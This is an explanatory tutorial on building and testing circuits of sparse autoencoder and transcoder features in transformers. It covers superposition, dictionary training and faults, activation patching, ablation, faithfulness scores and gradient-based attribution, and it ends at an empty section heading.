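# Building and testing circuits of sparse autoencoder features in transformers

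## What a feature circuit is

A feature circuit is a small graph that explains how a neural network produces one of its behaviours. Most of the nodes are features, which are learned directions in the network's internal activations. Each feature has an activation of zero on most inputs and, ideally, a meaning that a person can name. The edges are the causal effects of features on one another and on the output. Research on feature circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, and mostly concerns transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude.

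In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) traced how Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model, continues "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". In the early layers, features for a plural subject become active at the word "parents". They feed into later features that respond to anything suggesting a plural verb, and those raise the scores of "are" and other plural forms. This is a causal claim, so it can be tested by switching off the plural-subject features. If the model still prefers "are" as strongly as before, the explanation is wrong, or at least incomplete.

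The idea started with image models. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 2020 research programme that described neural networks as interpretable features joined by understandable algorithms. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to transformers. The first well-known circuits in language models used whole attention heads as nodes. One was for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of finishing "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". By mid-2024 researchers could extract features from models with billions of parameters, and features began to replace heads as the unit of analysis.

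### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector for each token, the embedding, and from then on keeps one running vector per token position, the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Both read the stream, compute something and add the result back in. With $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$:

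$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Layers only add to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth equals the embedding plus the outputs of every earlier component. Circuit work relies heavily on this because it lets a researcher measure how much each earlier component contributed to the vector at a late layer. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) notes that Pythia models differ slightly because their attention and MLP parts run in parallel. The MLP reads $h_{\ell-1}$, so attention heads in the same layer cannot affect the MLP's input.

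Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position by multiplying the stream by three learned matrices. For each position, the head takes the dot products of its query with the keys, scales them and applies a softmax to get weights, which form the attention pattern. The head then takes the weighted sum of the value vectors, multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream. In "The secretaries near the cars", an attention head has to carry the plural from "secretaries" to "cars", where the model predicts the verb. This step is hardly necessary in "The parents", because the subject is also the last word.

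The MLP treats each position separately. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$ are the MLP's neurons. Before an attention or MLP part reads the stream, a normalisation step divides the vector by its own size. RMSNorm, for instance, divides every entry by the root mean square of all the entries.

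Another matrix turns the final stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The usual measure for "The parents" is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". This equals the difference between the two log-probabilities, because the softmax's normalising term cancels.

Apart from constant bias terms, most of these steps are linear: the embedding lookup, the additions to the stream, the value and output matrices in attention, the two MLP matrices and the final map to logits. A linear step's output for a sum of inputs is the sum of its outputs for each input, so each input's contribution can be computed separately. Three operations are nonlinear: the softmax that produces attention patterns, the MLP's $\sigma$, and the division in normalisation. Suppose two features each push a ReLU neuron up by 0.6 and the neuron has a bias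 of −1. Either feature alone leaves the neuron at zero, but together they give 0.2, and there is no unique way to divide that 0.2 between them. Many circuit methods avoid this problem by freezing, which means holding a quantity such as the attention pattern at its value on the given prompt, so that the remaining computation is linear.

### From neurons to features

Researchers first tried using neurons as the nodes of a circuit, but many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Marks and colleagues show one in Pythia-70M that activates at the beginnings and ends of sentences and, more strongly, on tokens that contain capital letters or numbers. A circuit made of such neurons would be hard to describe in words even if every edge in it were correct.

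The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a model stores more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) trained small ReLU networks to represent five synthetic features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them in directions that overlap, because rare features are seldom active together. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) assumes far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features. In its example, two numbers, one for red and one for blue, can also store purple as (1, 1), so two dimensions hold three colours. This works as long as red and blue rarely appear as separate colours at the same time, since that would also be stored as (1, 1).

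Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point to a 2024 result in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own. They also note that feature-extraction methods can return readable features where no superposition exists, so the success of those methods does not establish that superposition occurs.

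A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the usual answer to polysemantic neurons. It is a wide network trained to rewrite an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of a few directions taken from a large stock:

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{b} + f_1\mathbf{v}_1 + f_2\mathbf{v}_2 + \dots + f_n\mathbf{v}_n + \mathbf{e}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is its activation (zero for most of the $n$ features), $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant and $\mathbf{e}$ is the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. The set of directions is called the dictionary. Marks and colleagues gave each dictionary 64 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, or 32,768 for Pythia-70M. In the residual stream, about 50 to 110 features were active on an average token. The error term accounted for between 1 and 15 per cent of the variance.

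The features were easier to interpret than neurons, but human raters still gave randomly chosen features an average of only 53 out of 100 for interpretability, compared with 33 for random neurons. The raters were machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, and "neuron" here meant any single coordinate of an activation vector. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) dispute that neurons are a bad basis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they argue that earlier comparisons used the wrong coordinates, those of the MLP's output instead of the neurons inside it.

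### Nodes, edges and the scope of a circuit

Because the equation above is exact, a researcher can replace $\mathbf{x}$ with the right-hand side as the model runs, without changing the model's output. The features and error terms then become variables in the model's computation. Together they form a very large graph, and a circuit is a small subgraph of it.

A node is one feature at one token position, so a plural-noun feature at "secretaries" and the same feature at "cars" count as two nodes. Each error term is also a node, which accounts for the part of the activation that the features don't explain. An edge runs from an earlier node to a later one, and its weight measures the causal effect of the first on the second. Researchers seldom claim that a circuit is the smallest possible, only that it is sufficient.

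Circuits differ in scope, and the narrowest describe a single prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build "attribution graphs", which record the direct linear effects between the features active on one input. In their running example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the matching letters. The model may not use the same paths for other acronyms. Even for short prompts, the unpruned graph can have millions of edges.

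Other circuits describe how a model performs a task. Marks and colleagues take many prompts built from the same template, compute the effect of every node and edge for each prompt, and keep the nodes and edges whose average effect is large. In ordinary text, positions don't line up across prompts, so they sum each feature's effects over all positions before averaging, and the feature appears in the circuit once.

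Averaging can put mechanisms side by side that work on different prompts. One of their circuits, for predicting the word "to", turned out to hold two. Some features handle words that an infinitive can follow directly ("They were excited to"), while others handle objects that come before one ("They asked us to"). Studies of coarser circuits suggest that this happens a lot:

- *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compared different templates for the same task, subject-verb agreement among them, and found that they trigger different circuits. In one comparison the overlap between two groups of prompts was almost zero.
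- In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits carried over from one variant of a task to another in fewer than half of the pairs tried.
- Franco and Rohr (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, extracted a circuit for each IOI prompt separately. The circuits fell into well-defined clusters, each with its own way of identifying the right name.

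The size of the unit also matters. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits of whole components stay much the same across prompts but also across unrelated tasks, whereas circuits of single MLP neurons differ between tasks but also between prompts. These four studies traced heads, MLP layers and neurons, so it is less clear how badly averaging blurs circuits of SAE features.

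A third approach reads connections straight from the weights, without any prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues explain why one would want this. Suppose an experiment on one prompt shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature. Would English surnames do the same? Are there prompts where the Polish feature is active and the later one stays silent? One prompt cannot answer either question, and an average over prompts hides what happened on each. They replace the MLPs with transcoders, wide sparse networks that predict an MLP's output from its input. The direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one at the same position then splits into two factors:

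$$\underbrace{z}_{\text{depends on the input}} \times \underbrace{\left(\mathbf{f}_{\text{dec}} \cdot \mathbf{f}'_{\text{enc}}\right)}_{\text{same for every input}}$$

Here $z$ is the earlier feature's activation, $\mathbf{f}_{\text{dec}}$ the direction it writes to the residual stream, and $\mathbf{f}'_{\text{enc}}$ the direction the later feature reads. The second factor, the weight between the two features, is the same for every input. It can be misleading, because two features may have a large weight between them and never be active together. Ameisen and colleagues found such global weights often harder to interpret than graphs for single prompts. The weights for two-digit addition were clear after they kept only the features active on at least ten of 10,000 sums.

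### Patching and ablation

Activation patching is the basic experiment for finding out whether a node matters. It needs two similar prompts. The researcher runs the model on "The parent" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The parents" and, partway through, overwrites one node with the saved value. If the node is the plural-subject feature, its activation drops to zero or close to it, and the model's preference for "are" should shrink. Marks and colleagues write this indirect effect as

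$$\mathrm{IE} = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

where $m$ is the measure of behaviour, here the logit difference, and "do" means that someone sets the value by hand.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the method only detects what differs between the two prompts. "The parents" and "The parent" differ only in number, so a feature that indicates that a verb should come next would show no effect, however much the model depends on it.

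The direction of the patch also matters. Copying a node's value from the altered prompt into the original tests whether the node is necessary, and copying from the original into the altered prompt tests whether it is sufficient. Suppose a later feature becomes active only when two earlier features, A and B, are both active. Breaking either one with its value from the altered prompt turns the later feature off, but restoring A alone in the altered prompt has no effect because B is still wrong. If either A or B is enough on its own, restoring one turns the later feature back on but breaking one has no effect, so a researcher who only breaks features one at a time would miss both.

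Patching a node changes the input of every downstream component that reads it. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines patching an edge as sending the new value to only one of these components, while the others still receive the original. Patching all of a node's outgoing edges at once is the same as patching the node.

Ablation removes a node's information by giving it a value that does not depend on the current prompt. Three choices are common.

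*Zero ablation* sets the node to zero. For a whole attention head or MLP, zero is an arbitrary value that the model may never produce, and the output can turn to noise. Zero is a more natural choice for an SAE feature, since it is the feature's value on most inputs. Marks and colleagues use zero ablation when they have no second prompt to compare with.

*Mean ablation* sets the node to its average over a dataset, and *resample ablation* sets it to its value on another input from that dataset. Both keep the model closer to its usual range. They also delete less information. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that they remove only information that varies across the dataset. If every prompt consists of "The" and a noun, information about that format remains, and the test isolates the difference between singular and plural nouns.

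Mean and resample ablation can still give different results. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that mean ablation inserts an average activation, while resample ablation averages the effects of many separate insertions. For example, if a feature is 4 on plural subjects and 0 on singular ones, and the two are equally common, mean ablation sets it to 2, a value it never takes. A later feature that activates only when its input is above 3 would never activate under mean ablation, but would activate half the time under resampling.

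### Faithfulness and completeness

With ablation in hand, one can score a whole circuit. Let $m(M)$ be the average of the measure for the full model $M$, $m(\varnothing)$ its average with every node ablated, and $m(C)$ its average when only the nodes of circuit $C$ keep their normal computation and all others are ablated. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

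Completeness is the same ratio for the circuit's complement $M \setminus C$, measured when we ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model alone. The ideal circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0, so, confusingly, a low completeness score means that the circuit is complete.

The numbers in this example are invented. The test prompts are all plural, and ablation sets a node to its mean over both singular and plural prompts.

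| Run | Average logit of "are" minus "is" |
|---|---|
| Full model, $m(M)$ | 4.0 |
| Every node ablated, $m(\varnothing)$ | 0.4 |
| Only the circuit intact, $m(C)$ | 3.1 |
| Only the circuit ablated, $m(M \setminus C)$ | 0.9 |

The 0.4 is a slight bias towards "are" that doesn't depend on the particular subject, so both formulas subtract it. Faithfulness is (3.1 − 0.4) / (4.0 − 0.4) = 0.75. Completeness is (0.9 − 0.4) / 3.6, or about 0.14. The circuit accounts for three quarters of the behaviour, and without it the model retains about a seventh. The two figures don't have to add up to 1, because both tests break any path that runs through nodes both inside and outside the circuit.

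If the last run had instead given 2.2, completeness would be 0.5 and faithfulness would still be 0.75. Half of the behaviour would remain after the circuit was ablated, which would suggest that the model has a second route to "are" that the circuit leaves out. The scores can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If some nodes outside the circuit favour "is", ablating them could raise $m(C)$ to 4.4 and faithfulness to 1.11.

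A circuit containing the entire model gets a perfect 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. The scores can therefore only be interpreted alongside the number of nodes in the circuit, and researchers usually plot them against it. Ameisen and colleagues use "completeness score" for a different measure, where higher is better. It is roughly the share of the important inputs in an attribution graph that do not come from error nodes.

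## Choosing and training the features

A concept that has no feature in the dictionary cannot appear as a node in the circuit, so the choice of dictionary limits what the circuit can show.

### The sparse autoencoder and its activation rules

An SAE has an encoder, which computes feature activations from an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from them:

$$\mathbf{f} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

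Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the direction the encoder reads for feature $i$. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction $\mathbf{v}_i$ that the feature adds to the reconstruction. The two can differ. The remainder $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the error term. The original training loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, pushes most activations to zero, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. Training code usually keeps every $\mathbf{v}_i$ at length 1. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by halving each $f_i$ and doubling each $\mathbf{v}_i$, without making the activations any sparser.

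Write $z_i$ for feature $i$'s score, the $i$-th entry of $W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$. Three rules for turning scores into activations are in common use:

- **ReLU** keeps every positive score: $f_i = \max(0, z_i)$.
- **TopK** keeps the $k$ largest positive scores and sets the rest to zero. A variant, BatchTopK, keeps the largest scores across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more than $k$ active features and others fewer.
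- **JumpReLU** gives each feature its own learned threshold $\theta_i$: $f_i = z_i$ if $z_i > \theta_i$, and 0 otherwise.

With ReLU, the L1 penalty makes the features sparse, but it also makes the activations of the remaining features too small, which is called shrinkage. TopK needs no penalty because $k$ fixes the number of active features. JumpReLU dictionaries usually have a penalty on that number, $\|\mathbf{f}\|_0$, instead of on the size of the activations. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses the penalty $\lambda \frac{2}{L^\star}(\|\mathbf{f}\|_0 - L^\star)^2$ to keep the count near a target $L^\star$. A tiny change in a threshold rarely changes the count, so the true gradient is almost always zero and training uses an approximate one.

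The choice of activation function affects the size of the circuit graph. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) trained ReLU and TopK dictionaries on the same layers of Llama-3.1-8B. TopK cut active features per token from around 150 to 50 with equal or better reconstruction, leaving about a third as many nodes to look through.

The activation function also affects what happens when someone intervenes. Suppose three features have scores of 5, 1.2 and 0.9, and switching off an earlier feature raises the third score to 1.3. Under ReLU, the third activation rises smoothly from 0.9 to 1.3. Under TopK with $k = 2$, the third activation jumps from 0 to 1.3, and the second drops from 1.2 to 0 even though its score hasn't changed. Under JumpReLU with all thresholds at 1, the third activation also jumps from 0 to 1.3, but the second stays at 1.2.

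In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) zeroed single features in five public pairs of TopK SAEs on adjacent layers of small Pythia models. This changed which features were active at the next layer in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. When it did, the features that entered or left the active set accounted for 73 to 84 per cent of the squared change in activations. In a ReLU pair, features that crossed zero accounted for only 5 per cent. An attribution graph shows only the features that were active before the intervention, so it omits any that enter. He et al. avoid the competition between features by training with TopK and then switching to a fixed threshold, set so that $k$ features are active on average.

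### Where to attach the dictionary

An SAE on the residual stream decomposes the combined output of all earlier layers. A plural-noun feature at layer 4 therefore shows that the information is present, but not which component added it. If the same feature exists in the dictionaries for layers 5 and 6, the graph will contain a chain of near-copies. An edge from one layer's residual stream to the next also combines the effects of attention and the MLP.

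SAEs on the outputs of components keep these apart. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, trained one on every module of GPT-2 that writes to the stream: the word embedding, each attention output and each MLP output. The stream at any depth is then a sum over the earlier dictionaries $S$:

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{S}\Big(\sum_i f_i^S \mathbf{v}_i^S + \mathbf{e}^S\Big) + \mathbf{p}$$

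where $\mathbf{p}$ is GPT-2's position embedding. Each term has a known origin, and information that merely passes through a layer needs no extra node. The drawback is that a feature on an MLP's output says nothing about how the MLP computed it. The MLP's nonlinearity still lies between that feature and the earlier ones.

Researchers training SAEs on attention outputs must also choose where to attach them. McDougall and colleagues attach theirs before the output matrix mixes the heads' outputs. Each head still has its own block of coordinates there, so a researcher can work out how much each head contributed to a feature. However, SAEs on attention outputs don't show why a head attended to a particular token.

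Studies disagree about which site gives the most accurate dictionaries. In Llama Scope, the residual stream generally did best. In Gemma Scope 2, unexplained variance was similar at every site, but residual-stream SAEs damaged the model's predictions more than the others. This is plausible because an error in the residual stream affects everything later layers read, while an error in one MLP's output affects only one of the terms that add up to the stream. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that in Qwen3-4B, SAEs on MLP outputs in the middle layers explained notably less variance, and SAEs on attention outputs harmed predictions most.

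### Reconstructing an activation or imitating a computation

A transcoder has almost the same equations as an SAE, but $\mathbf{x}$ is now the MLP's input and the target is the MLP's output:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{transcoder}} = \|\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) - (W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}})\|_2^2 + \text{sparsity penalty}$$

An SAE on the MLP's output breaks down the same vector as a transcoder, but its encoder takes that vector as input, after the MLP has computed it. A transcoder predicts the output from the MLP's input, so it can replace the MLP when someone traces edges. Using it this way adds a claim about how the MLP computes its output, and that claim can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might compute the right outputs by a different mechanism from the model's.

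A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) extends this to the whole model. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later MLP. With $\mathbf{a}^{\ell}$ for the feature activations at layer $\ell$, and $\mathbf{y}^\ell$ for the true MLP output, Ameisen and colleagues define

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x}^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

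$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLT}} = \sum_{\ell}\|\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} - \mathbf{y}^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\|\mathbf{W}^{\ell}_{\text{dec},i}\|\,a^{\ell}_i\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{W}^{\ell}_{\text{dec},i}$ concatenates all the vectors that feature $i$ writes. Because the tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active feature is penalized only slightly more than a moderately active one, and the penalty approximates a count of the active features.

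Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) give shorter graphs than per-layer transcoders, which need a new feature at each layer when a model strengthens the same concept over many layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the CLT collapsed into features at layer 1. On a prompt about capitals, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, and the CLT graph omits this. If the model works that way, the CLT graph is less faithful to it.

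Skip transcoders add a term $W_{\text{skip}}\mathbf{x}$ to the transcoder's output, so that a plain matrix can handle the linear part of the MLP's computation and the features handle the rest. McDougall and colleagues found that this lowered the error at a given number of active features, for both per-layer transcoders and CLTs. It also reduced the number of nodes needed to account for a given share of the influence on the output. However, whatever goes through the matrix has no feature of its own to inspect.

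### Checking a dictionary

Four measures are standard for evaluating sparse autoencoders. **L0** is the average number of active features per token. The **fraction of variance unexplained** is the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared error from always predicting the average activation. **Delta loss** is how much the model's next-token loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. An **automated interpretability** score measures how well a language model can predict which new passages activate a feature, using a description it wrote after reading examples where the feature is active.

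Small differences in definition can make figures hard to compare. He and colleagues divide the squared error by the squared length of the activation itself, without subtracting the average first, which flatters a dictionary if the average is large. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, rescale the loss into a "loss recovered" score:

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss, $H^*$ the loss with the reconstruction and $H_0$ the loss with the activation set to zero. Suppose these are 2.5, 2.7 and 10.5. The score is 0.975, which looks almost perfect mainly because zeroing the activation is so destructive. Delta loss, here 0.2, is easier to interpret.

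The main public releases make it possible to start without training anything:

| Release | Models | Attached to | Features per dictionary | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs; transcoders | 32K or 128K | About 50 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | The same, plus skip transcoders; CLTs for the two smallest models | 16K to 1M | Targets from 10 to 150 |
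| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Residual stream only | 32K to 128K | 50 or 100 |

The last of these comes from *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026). One of Llama Scope's 128K-feature dictionaries at layer 15 raises the loss by 0.162, which lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by about 15 per cent. The public TopK SAEs that Li tested left 6 to 17 per cent of the variance unexplained with 16 or 32 active features. Ameisen and colleagues' largest CLT for a small 18-layer model had an error of 11.5 per cent with 88 active features per token, compared with 21.7 per cent with 235 active features for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

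He et al. judged about 10 per cent of a sample of features to be uninterpretable, but looked only at each feature's strongest examples. McDougall et al. found that rarer features tend to score slightly better. Automated scores deserve some suspicion. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) cites a 2025 result that features from SAEs trained on transformers with random weights can also get plausible explanations.

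Good scores on reconstruction and sparsity don't guarantee useful features. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per token could in theory reconstruct every activation without explaining anything. They compared more than 200 SAEs and found that Matryoshka SAEs scored slightly worse on these measures but were much better at separating concepts. Matryoshka training requires smaller, nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own, which helps keep some features general.

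### How faults in the dictionary distort a graph

Reconstruction error appears in the graph as error nodes, which have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced backwards stops there. Ameisen and colleagues describe a bad case in which the model refuses a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the graph could not show where the refusal came from.

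Dead features, which never activate, don't appear in graphs. They waste capacity, and the concepts they might have represented end up in the error nodes. The Qwen Team added an extra loss term that left almost all its dictionaries with a negligible number of dead features. He and colleagues accepted about 10 per cent of features staying inactive over 100,000 tokens. Features that are active too often appear in many graphs and tend to be hard to interpret. McDougall and colleagues penalised them and could eliminate every feature active on more than 10 per cent of tokens.

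#### Feature splitting

In a wider dictionary, one general feature often splits into several specific ones. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for an uppercase "L". They detect splits by training a classifier on a few features at a time and checking whether adding another clearly improves it. *Tree SAE* (2026) requires F1, a score that combines precision and recall, to rise by more than 0.03.

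That split is harmless, but in a circuit, splitting can divide one cause among many nodes, each weak enough for pruning to remove. It can also make one mechanism look like several. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. To deal with splitting, they group related features by hand into "supernodes", which is slow and probably loses information. Smaller dictionaries split features less but miss more concepts. In a comparison by He and colleagues, the wider dictionary had a feature for Brexit, while the smaller one had only a general feature for historical movements.

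#### Feature absorption

Absorption is harder to notice. It can happen when one concept implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S". An SAE could activate both features on "short", but it can activate only one by building the S direction into the "short" feature and leaving the "starts with S" feature off. If the two directions are orthogonal unit vectors and equally strong, this reduces the L1 penalty from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$ without making the reconstruction worse.

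Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When they made feature 1 appear only together with feature 0, the SAE's feature for 0 did not activate when feature 1 was present.

They then found absorption in Gemma-2-2B too. One feature activated on most words starting with S but not on "short". A separate "short" feature pointed only slightly in the S direction, about a fifth as much as the main one, but was about five times as active. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on whether the model named the right first letter. The effect disappeared once they removed its S component. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

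Suppose that a dictionary has absorbed "plural noun" into a feature for "parents". The graph for "The parents" would run from the "parents" feature to the plural-verb features, without the plural-noun feature that appears in the graph for "The teachers". A researcher would see two mechanisms where the model may have one, and ablating the plural-noun feature would wrongly suggest that number doesn't matter in "The parents".

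Matryoshka training, which Gemma Scope 2 uses (*Announcing Gemma Scope 2*), reduces the problem. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) found that a softer form remains, in which both features are active but the general one weakens as the specific one gets stronger. The general feature would then appear in the graph, but its edges would be too small.

#### Dependence on the training seed

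Two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting weights can learn different features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that SAEs with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent of their features. TopK SAEs varied more between runs than ReLU SAEs.

Gerasimov and colleagues report more encouraging results. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each, and counted how often each feature had a close match in another run. The average was about 75 per cent, but few features were near it. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable features were rarer and often responded to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing them harmed reconstruction much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. As a group, the unstable features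 covered much the same region of activation space in every run, although their individual directions differed.

The most influential nodes in a circuit are probably among the more reproducible ones, but a graph can still change with the dictionary's training seed. Li found that a graph transferred from one seed's dictionary to another's loses much of its content if each dictionary keeps only its own active features. The lost content is in features that were almost selected.

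### What to choose

Which features to use depends on the question. A residual-stream SAE is enough for finding where a concept is present or for editing it. Transcoders are better for finding out how MLPs compute something, and studying a behaviour that depends on attention also requires features on the attention outputs. CLTs give the shortest graphs, but their size grows with the square of the number of layers, which is one reason they are scarce for large models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) built its circuits for Qwen-3 from per-layer transcoders with 163,840 features each. MLP neurons can also serve as features and need no training.

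Choosing the sparsity also involves a trade-off between precision and recall. Chanin and colleagues found that SAEs with few active features tend to have first-letter features that are precise but miss many cases, while SAEs with many active features tend to have ones that catch more cases but are less precise. They got the best results with 25 to 50 active features in the first half of Gemma-2-2B's layers and 50 to 100 in the second half, but they warn against treating these ranges as generally optimal because the best sparsity varied by letter. Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing dictionaries at several sparsity levels between 20 and 200 active features.

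Anyone training a dictionary for circuits should use plenty of data, even if the reconstruction already looks good. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared small training runs with one on 500 million tokens. Reconstruction was already close after 5 million tokens, but in one set of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, only 2 per cent of features closely matched the large run's after 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent did after 50 million.

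Using a public dictionary saves the work of training one, and it often works on the chat version of a model too. He et al. found no significant loss of quality when they applied dictionaries trained on Llama's base model to its chat model, except at the last layer. Gemma Scope 2 includes copies of some dictionaries trained with different seeds, so a researcher can rebuild a graph with a second copy and see which nodes reappear.

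## Scoring features and their connections

Activation patching gives the exact effect of a node, but it needs a separate model run for each node. Marks and colleagues attach 19 dictionaries to Pythia-70M, one to the word embeddings and one each to the attention output, MLP output and residual stream in each of the six layers. The averages they report add up to about 1,900 active features per token. Patching every active feature would take more than 11,000 runs for a six-token prompt, and over three million for 300 such prompts. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes that the computation required grows with the number of prompts times the number of nodes.

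Researchers therefore estimate the effects from gradients. A node's gradient is the rate at which the output measure changes as the node's value increases. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the model, computes the gradients for all nodes in a single backward pass.

### The algorithm

The method of Marks and colleagues has six steps:

1. At each of the 19 sites, replace the activation vector with the sum of its features, the constant and the error term.
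2. Choose a metric $m$ and a set of prompt pairs, such as "The parents" and "The parent".
3. Run the model on both prompts of each pair, store the value of every feature and error term, and backpropagate from $m$ to get the gradients.
4. Estimate each node's indirect effect from its gradient and the difference between its two stored values.
5. Average the estimates over all pairs and keep the nodes whose average is larger in absolute value than a threshold $T_N$.
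6. Estimate the effects of the edges between the remaining nodes, average them, and keep those above a second threshold $T_E$.

Steps 5 and 6 use absolute values because nodes that work against the behaviour also belong in the circuit. If the metric is "are" minus "is", a feature that helps the model choose "are" gets a negative score because patching it lowers the metric. Marks and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their helpful features have positive scores.

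In step 1, the error term is the original vector $\mathbf{x}$ minus the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, treated as a constant in the backward pass. Otherwise, the error would cancel any change a feature makes to $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, and every feature would get a gradient of zero. But with the error held constant, gradients no longer reach earlier layers correctly, so Marks and colleagues also copy the gradient at $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ straight to $\mathbf{x}$, as if the SAE were not there.

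The same gradients are available without any splicing, from an ordinary backward pass:

$$\nabla_{f_i} m = \nabla_{\mathbf{x}} m \cdot \mathbf{v}_i$$

A feature's gradient is the dot product of the feature's direction with the gradient of $m$ with respect to the activation vector. For a plural feature, it measures how much $m$ would change if the activation vector moved slightly in the plural direction.

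### Attribution patching

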